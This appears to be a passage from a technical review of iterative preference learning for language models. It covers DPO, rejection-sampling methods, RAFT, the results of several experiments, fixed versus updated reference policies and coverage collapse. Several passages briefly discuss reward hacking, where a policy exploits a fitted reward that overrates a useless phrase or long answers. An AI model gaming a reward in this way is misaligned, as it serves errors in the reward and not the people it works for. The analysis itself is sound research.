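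The bound still has an exponential constant, and it is larger than the previous one. Kang draws both responses from the current policy, so the proof picks up a factor of the probability ratio for each response and then squares the product. With paired comparisons and centered rewards of size at most $B$, the constant grows like $e^{8B/\eta}$. For $B=1$, that is about 3,000 at $\eta=1$ and more than $10^{34}$ at $\eta=0.1$.

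Kang's simulation reused the Bradley–Terry problem of Wu and colleagues, with 50 runs at each of $\eta=1$, 0.5 and 0.33. The temperature-zero regret was close to zero well before round 100. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a $1/n$ curve, with $R^2$ of 0.88 against 0.66 on a log scale. However, Kang chose a problem with a clear best response. The script tried random problems until it found one, the 47th, in which the best response always led by at least 0.2 in reward. The average lead in that problem was 1.9, enough for the better response to win 87% of comparisons.

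Such a gap is rare for language models because the best answer to a prompt usually has many paraphrases that people would like equally well. Kang suggests reading the condition as a separation between meaningfully different candidate responses, which is more plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover groups of equivalent answers. The top-ranked response may also be the wrong target, because always choosing it gives up the variety that the KL penalty may be meant to protect.

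## Running the loop with DPO and with rejection sampling

The guarantees so far all assume an oracle that returns the exact Gibbs policy for a fitted reward. No such oracle exists for language models, so developers have to train an approximation. Xiong and colleagues do this in two ways. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rejection sampling draws many responses from the reference policy and keeps each one with a probability that increases with its reward, so that the kept responses follow the Gibbs policy.

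### From the Gibbs formula to the DPO loss

Rearranging the Gibbs formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,a)=\eta\log\frac{\pi_r(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}+\eta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry likelihood contains only reward differences between two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels. Write $a^w$ for the response that won a comparison and $a^l$ for the one that lost. Substituting into the negative log-likelihood gives the DPO loss:

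$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\sum_{(x,a^w,a^l)\in\mathcal D}\log\sigma\Big(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^w|x)}{\pi_0(a^w|x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^l|x)}{\pi_0(a^l|x)}\Big).$$

The unknown is now the policy itself. A language model can compute the probability of a given response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so training never needs $Z$. It doesn't need a separate reward model either, because $\eta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plays the part of the reward. (Most DPO papers write $\beta$ for this $\eta$.)

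In the earlier example with one pair of responses, the better one won 77 of 100 votes, $\eta$ was 0.5 and the reference policy picked each response half the time. The DPO loss is smallest when $\eta$ times the log-odds of the better response equals $\log(77/23)$, so the trained policy picks that response with probability 0.92. Fitting the reward first and then applying the Gibbs formula gives the same probability.

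This agreement holds whenever the policies that DPO searches over are exactly the Gibbs policies of the rewards that maximum likelihood would search over, with the same data, $\pi_0$ and $\eta$. DPO then solves the same optimization problem in a different variable, so its minimizer is the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward. For linear rewards, the condition requires the policies to be those proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\langle\theta,\phi\rangle/\eta)$, with $\theta$ of length at most $B$. DPO would then be the logistic regression on feature differences that the theory analyzes.

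A language model doesn't satisfy the condition, since its log-ratio to $\pi_0$ can be almost any function of the response. One effect is that the limit $B$ no longer applies. If the better response wins all 100 votes, the linear fit stops at $B$, but the language model's DPO loss keeps falling as the loser's probability goes to zero. In practice, only the length of training limits how far that probability falls.

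### What the loss leaves undetermined

The other effect concerns coverage. Xiong and colleagues consider DPO with unlimited data, where both responses in each pair come from some policy $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$. The loss then fixes the ratio $\pi(a^1|x)/\pi(a^2|x)$ at its optimal value for every pair of responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ can produce, but does not constrain responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ never produces.

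For the prompt with responses A, B and C and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, the optimal policy at $\eta=1$ has probabilities 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. If people only compare A with B, DPO learns that A should be 1.21 times as likely as B. A policy that picks C 90% of the time, A 5.5% and B 4.5% has the same loss as the optimal one, and so does a policy that almost never picks C but keeps the same ratio of A to B.

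For DPO to reach the optimal policy, the data therefore have to include every response that the optimal policy can give. Learning a linear reward requires covering far fewer responses, because if C differs from A along the same feature direction as B does, comparisons of A with B also determine C's reward. Xiong and colleagues see this as an argument for modeling the reward separately, since the number of comparisons needed then depends on the complexity of the reward rather than that of the language model. A reward for politeness can be a fairly simple function even when the policy has billions of parameters. Real language models do generalize to responses outside the data, but no theorem here describes how.

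The offline algorithm deals with poor coverage by subtracting an uncertainty penalty $\Gamma(x,a)$ from the fitted reward, and Xiong and colleagues show that DPO can include the same penalty. Repeating the substitution adds a margin, $\Gamma(x,a^w)-\Gamma(x,a^l)$, inside the sigmoid. If the winner is the more uncertain response, the margin is positive and training raises the winner's probability less. In the pair example, a margin of 0.5 lowers the better response's probability from 0.92 to 0.80. Again, nobody has a formula for $\Gamma$ in a neural network. One heuristic is to train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of their scores, but DPO was supposed to avoid the need for reward models.

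### Responses that include tool output

The link between DPO and the Gibbs policy needs another condition when a response takes several steps. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve math problems by writing code, reading the interpreter's output and continuing, for up to six rounds. In this setting, the optimal policy is a Gibbs policy at every step, with the value of what can still follow in place of the reward.

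The sum of the log-ratios over all the steps equals the total reward of the solution, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and a luck term, which measures how much better or worse the outside messages turned out than the model could expect. An interpreter normally returns the same output for the same code, so here the luck term is zero and DPO still works. The loss adds up the log-ratios of the tokens that the model wrote and skips those that the interpreter wrote. If the outside messages came from a person, who might reply in many ways, the luck term would not be zero, and this version of DPO would credit the policy for fortunate replies.

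Leaving the interpreter's tokens out of the training loss raised accuracy on the harder of two math benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points in four models with 7 or 9 billion parameters. The baseline was ordinary iterative DPO, which also trained the model to predict the interpreter's output.

### The loop with DPO

Online iterative DPO puts the loss into the batch protocol:

1. Train a first policy with DPO on the offline comparisons, or start from $\pi_0$ if there are none.
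2. Draw a batch of prompts. For each one, sample a response from the current policy and another from a second policy.
3. Ask people which response is better, and add the labelled pairs to all the earlier ones.
4. Reset the model's weights to those of $\pi_0$ and run DPO on the pooled comparisons, with $\pi_0$ in the denominators of the loss.
5. Go back to step 2. At the end, keep the round whose model does best on a validation set.

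In step 4, $\pi_0$ is both the reference in the loss and the starting point of training. With exact optimization only the reference would matter, because the minimizer doesn't depend on where training starts. In practice, training stops before the minimum, so the starting weights matter too.

The earlier decomposition of the loss in $J$ extends easily to a policy that training hasn't fully optimized. Let $\hat\pi$ be the exact Gibbs policy of the fitted reward and $\pi$ the policy that training actually produced. Then

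$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\phi(x,\pi)-\phi(x,\pi^*)\rangle-\eta\,\mathbb E_xD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)+\eta\,\mathbb E_xD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\hat\pi).$$

The last term is new. It is the loss caused by an imperfect oracle, and more comparisons don't reduce it. In the pair example, the noise in 100 votes causes a loss of 0.0034. Stopping training when the better response has a probability of 0.7 causes a loss of 0.058, about 17 times as much.

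Practitioners can't easily tell how large this term is. Xiong and colleagues found that the DPO model with the lowest validation loss typically didn't have the highest reward. The best model could appear after two or three passes over the data, when DPO was already overfitting. The validation loss measures how well the implied reward predicts new votes, which is evidently different from how good the policy's own responses are.

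Much of the theory's setting changes on the way to this algorithm:

| Assumption in the theory | In iterative DPO |
|---|---|
| Exact Gibbs policy after every refit | A few passes of gradient descent |
| Reward linear in known features | Reward implied by the language model's probabilities |
| Second policy chosen by uncertainty | The reference policy, or best-of-8 sampling |
| Number of batches grows with the number of features | Two or three batches |
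| Votes follow the Bradley–Terry model | Depends on who or what supplies the labels |
| Refit on all past comparisons | Kept |
| KL penalty measured from $\pi_0$ | Kept here, dropped in some later work |

Xiong and colleagues used a reward model in place of people to choose between responses. They don't describe adding any randomness to its choices, so the response with the higher score seems to have won every time. A reward gap of 0.01 then produces the same label as a gap of 5. The labels depend only on the order of the rewards, not their size, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gaps implied by the policy grow. With enough data and training, the policy would end up picking the top-scoring response every time, whatever the value of $\eta$. How far the policy moves here depends on both $\eta$ and the amount of training, and the Gibbs policy for the true reward is no longer the target.

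The math experiments have the same feature. A correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0. Under Bradley–Terry, the correct answer would win 73% of comparisons, but with the answer checker it wins every time.

### Sampling from the Gibbs policy by rejection

Rejection sampling needs a reward function but no training. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward any response to the prompt can get. Draw a response $a$ from $\pi_0$ and accept it with probability

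$$\exp\Big(\frac{r(a)-r_{\max}}{\eta}\Big).$$

The chance of drawing $a$ and then accepting it is $\pi_0(a)e^{r(a)/\eta}$ times a constant, so accepted responses follow the Gibbs policy exactly. The method doesn't use $Z$, and it works for any bounded reward.

The problem with rejection sampling is its low acceptance rate, which averages $Ze^{-r_{\max}/\eta}$. If the average response scores 1 below the best one and $\eta=0.1$, this can be as low as $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. (Xiong and colleagues give 0.00004.) At that rate, the sampler needs about 22,000 responses to accept one, and twice as many for a pair.

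The acceptance rate of $e^{-10}$ is a worst case. By Jensen's inequality, the rate is at least $\exp(-\text{average gap}/\eta)$, and it can be far higher. In the example with A, B and C, the average gap is 0.75, which guarantees a rate of only 0.06%. The actual rate is 10%, because the reference policy picks the best response 10% of the time. Rejection sampling is slow when good responses are rare under $\pi_0$, which is also when greedy sampling needs the most comparisons.

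Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) uses this sampler to give DPO better data. It fits a reward model to the offline comparisons, draws responses by rejection sampling, pairs them, labels each pair with the fitted reward, and runs DPO on the result. The idea is that DPO learns mostly about the responses in its data, so the data should come from the target policy.

In practice RSO generates a fixed pool of $K$ responses per prompt and picks from that pool. This always yields enough pairs, but the pairs may not follow the Gibbs policy. Only responses in the pool can be picked, so no way of choosing from $K$ draws can make a response more than $K$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta=0.1$, the Gibbs policy can raise a rare response's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. The KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is likewise at most $\log K$, which is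 4.2 for a pool of 64. Xiong and colleagues note that PPO runs can reach a divergence of more than 25 from the starting model, which would require a pool of at least 72 billion responses per prompt.

### Splitting the path into steps

Xiong and colleagues' remedy, multi-step RSO, goes through a series of Gibbs policies with falling KL coefficients (normalization omitted):

$$\pi_0\;\to\;\pi_0e^{r/\eta_1}\;\to\;\pi_0e^{r/\eta_2}\;\to\;\cdots\;\to\;\pi_0e^{r/\eta_N},\qquad \eta_1>\eta_2>\dots>\eta_N=\eta .$$

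The sampler moves from one policy to the next by accepting each response with probability $\exp\big((r-r_{\max})(1/\eta_i-1/\eta_{i-1})\big)$. If $\eta_i=N\eta/i$, every step raises $1/\eta_i$ by the same amount. When $r$ is on average 1 below $r_{\max}$ and $\eta=0.1$, using $N=11$ steps gives an acceptance rate of at least $e^{-10/11}\approx 0.40$ at each step. The rate never falls, because each policy favors high rewards more than the last.

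The eleven-step method needs fewer draws than the one-step method because a model is trained on the accepted responses after each step, and the next step can draw as many new responses as it needs from that improved model. Filtering the same responses eleven times would not reduce the number of draws, since the acceptance rates of all the steps multiply to exactly the acceptance rate of the one-step method. In the worst case, the one-step method needs about 550 million draws to collect 25,000 accepted responses. Eleven steps that each collect 25,000 need under 700,000 draws in total, but developers have to train a model between steps, and each training run introduces its own errors.

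The method Xiong and colleagues tested was much coarser, with three steps at coefficients 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and 25,000 prompts each. The last step raises $1/\eta$ from 3.3 to 10, so if the average gap were still 1, that step's acceptance rate could be as low as 0.001. They also tried coefficients from 0.5 to 3 for the RSO sampler, against DPO's 0.1, and found that RSO worked better with a larger coefficient than DPO's. The RSO samples therefore came from a policy much closer to $\pi_0$ than the one the theory calls for.

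### RAFT, and what iteration alone can do

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is a simpler way to train on a fixed reward model. The current policy generates $n$ responses to each prompt and is then fine-tuned on the one the reward model scores highest. This process repeats with the updated policy.

RAFT is only loosely related to the KL penalty. If the policy learns to imitate the winners perfectly, then after $k$ rounds it matches best-of-$n^k$ sampling from $\pi_0$, because the best of $n$ draws from a best-of-$n$ policy is the best of $n^2$ draws from the original. For $n=8$, the earlier formula bounds the KL divergence from $\pi_0$ at 1.2 after one round, 3.2 after two and 5.2 after three. RAFT has no $\eta$ to make it settle, so the developer has to decide when to stop. It also uses only the order of the rewards, not their size.

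RSO, multi-step RSO and RAFT are offline methods, because they can run for many rounds without new human comparisons. In the decomposition above, RSO and its multi-step version reduce the last term, which measures how far the trained policy is from the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward. RAFT can also reduce this term until it overshoots that policy. The first term contains the error in the reward itself, which shrinks only with new human comparisons. Even if multi-step RSO reached the Gibbs policy exactly, it would still reproduce the reward model's mistakes. Xiong and colleagues rank such methods below collecting new human labels, because a fitted reward model becomes unreliable once the policy has moved far from the data.

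### The experiments on small models

Xiong and colleagues compared these methods in an experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. They started with Open-LLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and used prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They used the reward model UltraRM-13B in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward.

The offline methods had 77,000 labelled pairs. The hybrid method started with 25,000 offline pairs and collected 52,000 more, for the same total. Its three iterations were one round of offline DPO followed by two online batches. In each new pair, one response came from the current policy and the other from $\pi_0$. The KL coefficient was 0.1 throughout.

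| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts | GPT-4's score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 0.50 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 0.65 |

In the last column, a win counts 1 and a tie 0.5 over 100 prompts. The unfamiliar prompts came from UltraFeedback, a different dataset.

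The hybrid method beat DPO with the same number of labels, which was the main claim. It did so even though Xiong and colleagues used the gold reward to choose DPO's best checkpoint. They also plotted reward against KL divergence from $\pi_0$, and each iteration of the hybrid method got more reward than the one before at the same divergence. Comparing at equal divergence matters because a policy can often get more reward by moving further from $\pi_0$, and the table reports reward without subtracting the KL penalty.

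Multi-step RSO used no new labels, yet it came within 0.08 of the hybrid method and achieved 85% of that method's improvement over DPO. Most of the gain may therefore come from training on better responses, and much less from having the simulated human label them. GPT-4 preferred the hybrid method by a wider margin (0.65 against 0.57), but with 100 prompts that difference is within sampling error. On unfamiliar prompts, the paper reports a GPT-4 score of 0.59 for the hybrid method, but its count of wins, losses and ties gives 0.52. That count is identical to RSO's, so one of the two figures is probably a copying mistake.

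The hybrid model's responses also grew longer, with average lengths (presumably in tokens) of 161, 243 and 263 after the first, second and third iterations. Reward models tend to favor long answers, and Xiong and colleagues concede that some of the gain may come from this. But length can't explain every difference in reward. DPO's responses averaged 241 and multi-step RSO's 240, yet their gold rewards differ by 0.44.

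A second experiment used a stronger starting model, Zephyr-SFT, with 7 billion parameters. The loop was purely online, and the second response in each pair was the best of eight. After three iterations, the model won 24.17% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, after a correction for length (30.49% without it). It overtook offline DPO and RAFT at the second iteration. The paper's introduction highlights a higher figure, 34.79%, but more than 10 of those percentage points came from a stronger reward model, filtered prompts and extra prompts written by ChatGPT, not from the loop.

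The best-of-8 design also understates the work that labeling would take with people. DPO has no reward model of its own, so UltraRM-13B apparently both picked the best of the eight responses and judged the final pair. A person in that role would have to rank eight responses for every label. If the other response in the pair is an independent draw, the best of eight wins with probability 8/9, so the label itself carries only about half a bit of information.

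These experiments are decent evidence that a few rounds of DPO on fresh responses beat one round on old ones, at least when a single consistent scorer supplies the labels. They can't test the guarantees, because the rewards weren't linear, no step of the algorithm measured uncertainty, and two or three batches are too few to show how the loss depends on the number of comparisons or features. The reward model that labelled the training data also did most of the grading, and its labels have none of the disagreement found among human raters.

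### How much each round adds

Two later experiments have round-by-round results. In the math experiments, Xiong and colleagues split 60,000 prompts into three rounds. For each prompt, the current model generated 20 solutions and the previous round's model generated 10, and a program checked the final answers. Each round produced 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution.

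In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. The first round used human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. After each round, the current model wrote new responses, and UltraRM-13B scored them to form the pairs for the next round. Fu and Xue reversed a fixed share of the labels at random to test how label errors affect the loop. GPT-4.1-nano then judged how often each round's responses beat those of the starting model. For both experiments, the table shows results for loops that also updated the reference policy every round.

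| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K), Gemma 7B, % correct | 77.5 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| Harder math (MATH), Gemma 7B, % correct | 46.1 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Chat, no labels reversed, % wins | 50 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Chat, 10% reversed, % wins | 50 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Chat, 30% reversed, % wins | 50 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |

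The first round brings the largest gain in every row. With no labels reversed, the gains in chat roughly halve each round, from 8.2 to 3.8 to 1.9 points. The theory predicts shrinking gains even when everything works. If the loss falls like $1/n$ and all rounds are the same size, the second, third and fourth rounds remove a half, a sixth and a twelfth of the loss left after the first. In math the third round added more than the second, but differences of about one point are close to the sampling error on test sets of 1,319 and 5,000 problems.

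RAFT scored lower than the iterative DPO loop for all four math models, by between 2.0 and 4.3 points averaged over the two benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to RAFT learning only from correct solutions, whereas DPO also learns from incorrect ones. The starting models had already trained on a large set of selected correct solutions, so training on more of them with RAFT probably helped less.

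A drop between rounds is harder to reconcile with the theory, because more comparisons should not make the policy worse. With 10% of labels reversed, the chat policy lost 1.8 points in the third round. A drop of that size on 1,000 test prompts could be chance, but the win rate on unfamiliar prompts also fell, from 57.4% to 51.1%, as did the UltraRM-13B score.

Fu and Xue attribute the drop to errors that build up because each round's model becomes the reference for the next. That is plausible, but by their description, each round also trains on only the newest labels. The theoretical loop pools all labels, so later labels can outweigh earlier mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

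Fu and Xue also reversed 70% of the labels in another test, and the win rate fell from 49.2% to 46.7% and then 42.8%. They describe this as noise building up over the rounds. A simpler reading is that the loop learned the wrong preference a little better each round because most of the labels were wrong.

Neither experiment ran for more than three rounds or collected new human labels. If the gains on chat without reversed labels kept halving, the win rate would level off at about 66%, but three data points from one small model are weak evidence for this forecast.

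## Keeping or updating the reference policy

In the DPO loop above, every round measures KL divergence from the original reference policy $\pi_0$. Many teams change this and put the newest model in the denominators of the loss, so that each round penalizes distance from the policy the previous round produced. If $\hat r_t$ is the reward estimate in round $t$, the two designs are

$$\text{fixed:}\quad \pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r_t]-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

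$$\text{updated:}\quad \pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat r_t]-\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{t-1}).$$

The first round is the same in both. From the second round on, the two loops are maximizing different objectives.

### What repeated updates add up to

Suppose the reward $r$ stays the same in every round and the optimization is exact. The first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0e^{r/\eta}$. The second round starts from $\pi_1$ and gives $\pi_2\propto\pi_1e^{r/\eta}\propto\pi_0e^{2r/\eta}$. After $T$ rounds,

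$$\pi_T\;\propto\;\pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r}{\eta}\Big).$$

This is the Gibbs policy for the reward $r$, the original reference $\pi_0$ and a KL coefficient of $\eta/T$. For example, setting $\eta=0.1$ and updating the reference for five rounds gives a KL coefficient of 0.02 relative to the starting model.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks the better one 10% of the time. With $\eta=0.5$, each update multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

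| Round | Better response, fixed reference | Better response, updated reference | KL from π0, updated | J, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 2.15 | −0.10 |

With a fixed reference, the policy reaches the maximum of $J$ in one round and stays there. With an updated reference, it goes past the maximum, and after two rounds it scores lower on $J$ than the untrained model, although its expected reward, which here equals the probability of the better response, keeps rising. Which policy is better depends on whether the goal is to maximize $J$ or the raw reward.

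The updated loop is a case of mirror descent, a general optimization method that takes repeated steps and measures the length of each step from the current point. Its convergence on raw reward follows from the formula for $\pi_T$. Let $\mathcal Y^*$ be the set of best responses to a prompt and $r_{\max}$ their reward. Sampling from $\pi_0$ until a best response appears gives a policy with reward $r_{\max}$ and KL divergence $\log(1/\pi_0(\mathcal Y^*))$ from $\pi_0$. Since $\pi_T$ maximizes reward minus $\eta/T$ times the divergence, it does at least as well as that policy, and so

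$$r_{\max}-\mathbb E_{\pi_T}[r]\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(\mathcal Y^*)}.$$

The gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$, and the bound depends on the starting model's probability of a best response only through its logarithm. In the example, the bound after three rounds is 0.38 and the actual gap is 0.02.

### Old estimates stay in the policy

In the real loop, the reward estimate changes every round. The same calculation then gives

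$$\pi_T\;\propto\;\pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r_1+\hat r_2+\dots+\hat r_T}{\eta}\Big).$$

If the reference is updated each round and rewards are linear, the final policy's exponent contains the sum of all the fitted weight vectors. With a fixed reference, only $\hat r_T$ appears, because each round discards the previous policy. This matters because $\hat r_T$ is fitted to the most data, whereas $\hat r_1$ is fitted to a single batch.

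Suppose that in the two-response example a misleading first batch makes the first fit put the rewards in the wrong order. Both designs then pick the better response only 1.5% of the time. If the second fit is right, the fixed-reference policy picks it 45% of the time after the second round. The updated policy only undoes the mistake in that round, which brings it to 10%. It reaches 45% after the third round, two rounds later than it would have without the mistake. If both responses in each pair come from the current policy, its second batch also contains very few examples of the better response.

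Random errors partly average out. If every batch has the same size and tests the same pair, the fit after $T$ rounds is roughly the average of $T$ independent measurements, each with standard error $s$. Its variance is $s^2/T$. The sum of the first $T$ fits has variance

$$s^2\Big(2T-1-\tfrac12-\dots-\tfrac1T\Big),$$

so its error grows like $\sqrt T$, while the true reward difference in the sum grows like $T$. If one response really is better, the updated loop will therefore find it.

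Errors matter more when two responses are equally good. Suppose the reference picks each half the time, $\eta=0.5$, and each round adds 100 votes on the pair. After ten rounds, with an error of one standard deviation, the fixed-reference policy picks the response favored by the error 53% of the time, and the updated policy picks it 84% of the time. Both policies earn the same reward, but updating the reference turns voting noise into a strong preference and reduces variety.

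Systematic errors don't average out. If the fitted reward overrates a useless phrase by 0.1 in every round and $\eta=0.1$, this error raises the odds of the phrase by a factor of 2.7 with a fixed reference. After three updates of the reference, the factor is 20. The KL penalty limits the damage from reward hacking, but updating the reference loosens that limit every round.

A team can weaken the penalty without keeping the old reward estimates by leaving $\pi_0$ as the reference and using the coefficient $\eta/t$ in round $t$. The resulting policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(t\,\hat r_t/\eta)$. With a perfect reward, this gives the same policies as updating the reference, and with an estimated one it uses only the latest fit. The decreasing coefficients resemble those in multi-step rejection sampling. The drawback is that every round has to train a policy further from the reference.

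### Reach and step size

The guarantees for the KL-penalized loop assume a fixed reference, because otherwise the target used to measure regret changes between rounds. Updating the reference also loosens the limit on how far a Gibbs policy can move from its starting point. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of any response can grow by a factor of at most $e^{1/\eta}$ with a fixed reference, but by up to $e^{T/\eta}$ after $T$ updates. At $\eta=1$ and ten rounds, the limit rises from 2.7 to 22,000. Greedy sampling needs the smaller limit to keep old comparisons relevant to the current policy. In their work on math agents, Xiong and colleagues describe both designs but prove a regret bound only for the fixed reference. They suggest that existing analyses of mirror descent could be adapted to comparison data to cover the updated reference.

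The looser limit is also the reason to update the reference. Suppose the best response has a probability of one in a million under $\pi_0$, its reward is 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and $\eta=0.1$. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy picks the best response about 2% of the time. After two policy updates that each use the previous policy as the reference, it does so 99.8% of the time. But the learner must first learn that the response is good. A batch of 25,000 pairs drawn from $\pi_0$ has only about a 5% chance of containing it, so the fitted reward would usually have to generalize from other responses.

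The remaining argument for updating is that it splits a large change into smaller ones. In the two-response example, a fixed reference would need $\eta=0.167$ to reach 98%, multiplying the odds by 403 in one optimization. The updated loop multiplies them by 7.4 in each of three optimizations. This difference matters only when optimization is inexact, as it is in real training, and recent theory has concentrated on that case.

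### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask when training by gradient steps can make full use of a good starting model. They measure the quality of a policy by

$$C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\Big[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y_x^*|x)}\Big],$$

the average number of samples needed to see a best response. They call this response coverage, and a lower number is better. (It is a different quantity from the coverage of feature directions by comparisons.) In the two-response example, $C_{\pi_0}$ is 10. Best-of-$N$ sampling from the starting model fails to return a best response with probability at most $C_{\pi_0}/N$, so 1,000 samples would keep the failure rate below 1%. Huang and colleagues want training algorithms whose cost depends on the starting model in a similarly mild way.

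Their setting differs from iterative preference learning because the learner observes each response's reward directly and aims to maximize raw expected reward, using the KL penalty only as a tool.

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO, doesn't always keep $C_\pi$ small. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a starting model with $C_{\pi_0}\le6$. The learner uses exact gradients and has a separate parameter for every response. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and stay there, it must pass through a policy whose $C_\pi$ is exponential in $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, and the number of steps is at least proportional to that $C_\pi$. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the probability of the best response would fall to about 1 in 22,000 before the learner reached $\epsilon=0.01$. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't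 prevent this, whatever its coefficient.

This is surprising, because the expected reward rises throughout. The formula for the gradient helps to explain it. In a softmax policy, the derivative of expected reward with respect to the parameter of response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb E_\pi[r]\big).$$

A policy gradient step can raise the logit of a common response more than that of a rare one, even if the rare one is better. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0.95 and 0 and probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The derivatives of the mean reward with respect to their logits are 0.027, 0.060 and −0.087. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 raises the mean reward from 0.8650 to 0.8673 but lowers the probability of the best response from 0.2000 to 0.1995. A Gibbs update always raises the probability of the best response because its exponent has no factor of $\pi(y)$.

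The KL penalty fails because its coefficient has to be of order $\epsilon$ for the policy to get within $\epsilon$ of the best reward. A penalty that weak has little corrective effect until the best response has become exponentially rare.

An exact policy oracle would skip this process and return the Gibbs policy directly, so the bound above with $T=1$ would apply. Coverage collapse is therefore an optimization problem, and it belongs to the term in the loss that measures how far the trained policy is from the Gibbs policy.

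### What resets guarantee

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to make the newest policy the reference and use a strong penalty. They call the procedure approximate policy mirror descent. In each outer round, training only has to get close to the Gibbs policy $\propto\pi_te^{r/\eta}$, which lies near its starting point. Suppose that in all $T$ rounds the trained policy $\pi_{t+1}$ satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\text{exact target}\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{64\,C_{\pi_0}\,T^2\log(eT)} .$$

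Then the final policy's reward is within $\eta\log(2C_{\pi_0})/T$ of the best possible, almost the same bound as with exact steps. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

The condition is strict. In the two-response example with three rounds, the right-hand side is about 0.00008, so the first round has to end within roughly 0.6 percentage points of 45.1%. The guaranteed gap in reward is still 0.50, while the actual gap with exact steps is 0.02. For 50 rounds, "most prompts" means a guaranteed share of only 77%, which wouldn't reach 90% until $T$ was about 26 billion.

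To show that training can meet the condition, Huang and colleagues turn to softmax linear policies, which are proportional to $\exp(\langle\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle)$ for known features. The reward is linear in the same features. This closely matches the linear model of preference learning, and an exact round simply adds $\theta^*/\eta$ to the policy's weights. Let $B$ here be the product of the largest feature length and the length of $\theta^*$. For a version of PPO without clipping, with a KL coefficient equal to $B$, they prove that the total number of gradient steps is at most of order

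$$\frac{C_{\pi_0}B^3}{\epsilon^3},$$

up to logarithms, and that the number of samples is larger by a factor of about $d$. The proof works because the strong penalty keeps the policy close to both its reference and its target during each round. The ratios of probabilities stay below $e^8$ and $e^4$, which are constants but not small ones. So the theorem replaces an exponential cost with a polynomial one, though with a much worse dependence on $\epsilon$ than the $1/\epsilon$ of best-of-$N$ sampling.

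Their variant of an algorithm called Rebel is closer to DPO. It draws two responses from the current policy and fits the difference in their log-ratios to the difference in their rewards:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^1|x)}{\pi_t(a^1|x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a^2|x)}{\pi_t(a^2|x)}-\big(r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^2)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The unknown normalizer cancels, as it does in DPO. For softmax linear policies, the loss is a convex quadratic in the weights, and the sample bound depends on $d$ only logarithmically. A related loss, which Moonshot AI used to train its Kimi models, subtracts an average reward instead of the normalizer. This introduces a bias towards the current policy. Huang and colleagues need a stronger penalty to control it, and their bound is of order $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$.

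Huang and colleagues also argue that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse, because it has the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective. This doesn't follow from their lower bound, since two methods can share an optimum and approach it in very different ways. For softmax linear policies, the squared-loss version of DPO with a fixed reference is also a convex quadratic, and its gradient lacks the factor of $\pi(y)$. This method may still fail if training stops early or the current policy no longer samples good responses, but the theorem covers neither case.

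The theory also gives a reason to be careful about updating the reference. With a fixed reference, the next round can discard a badly trained policy. With an updated one, it builds on that policy, and Huang and colleagues warn that errors then compound. They also note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, which makes it doubtful that real runs meet the accuracy condition.

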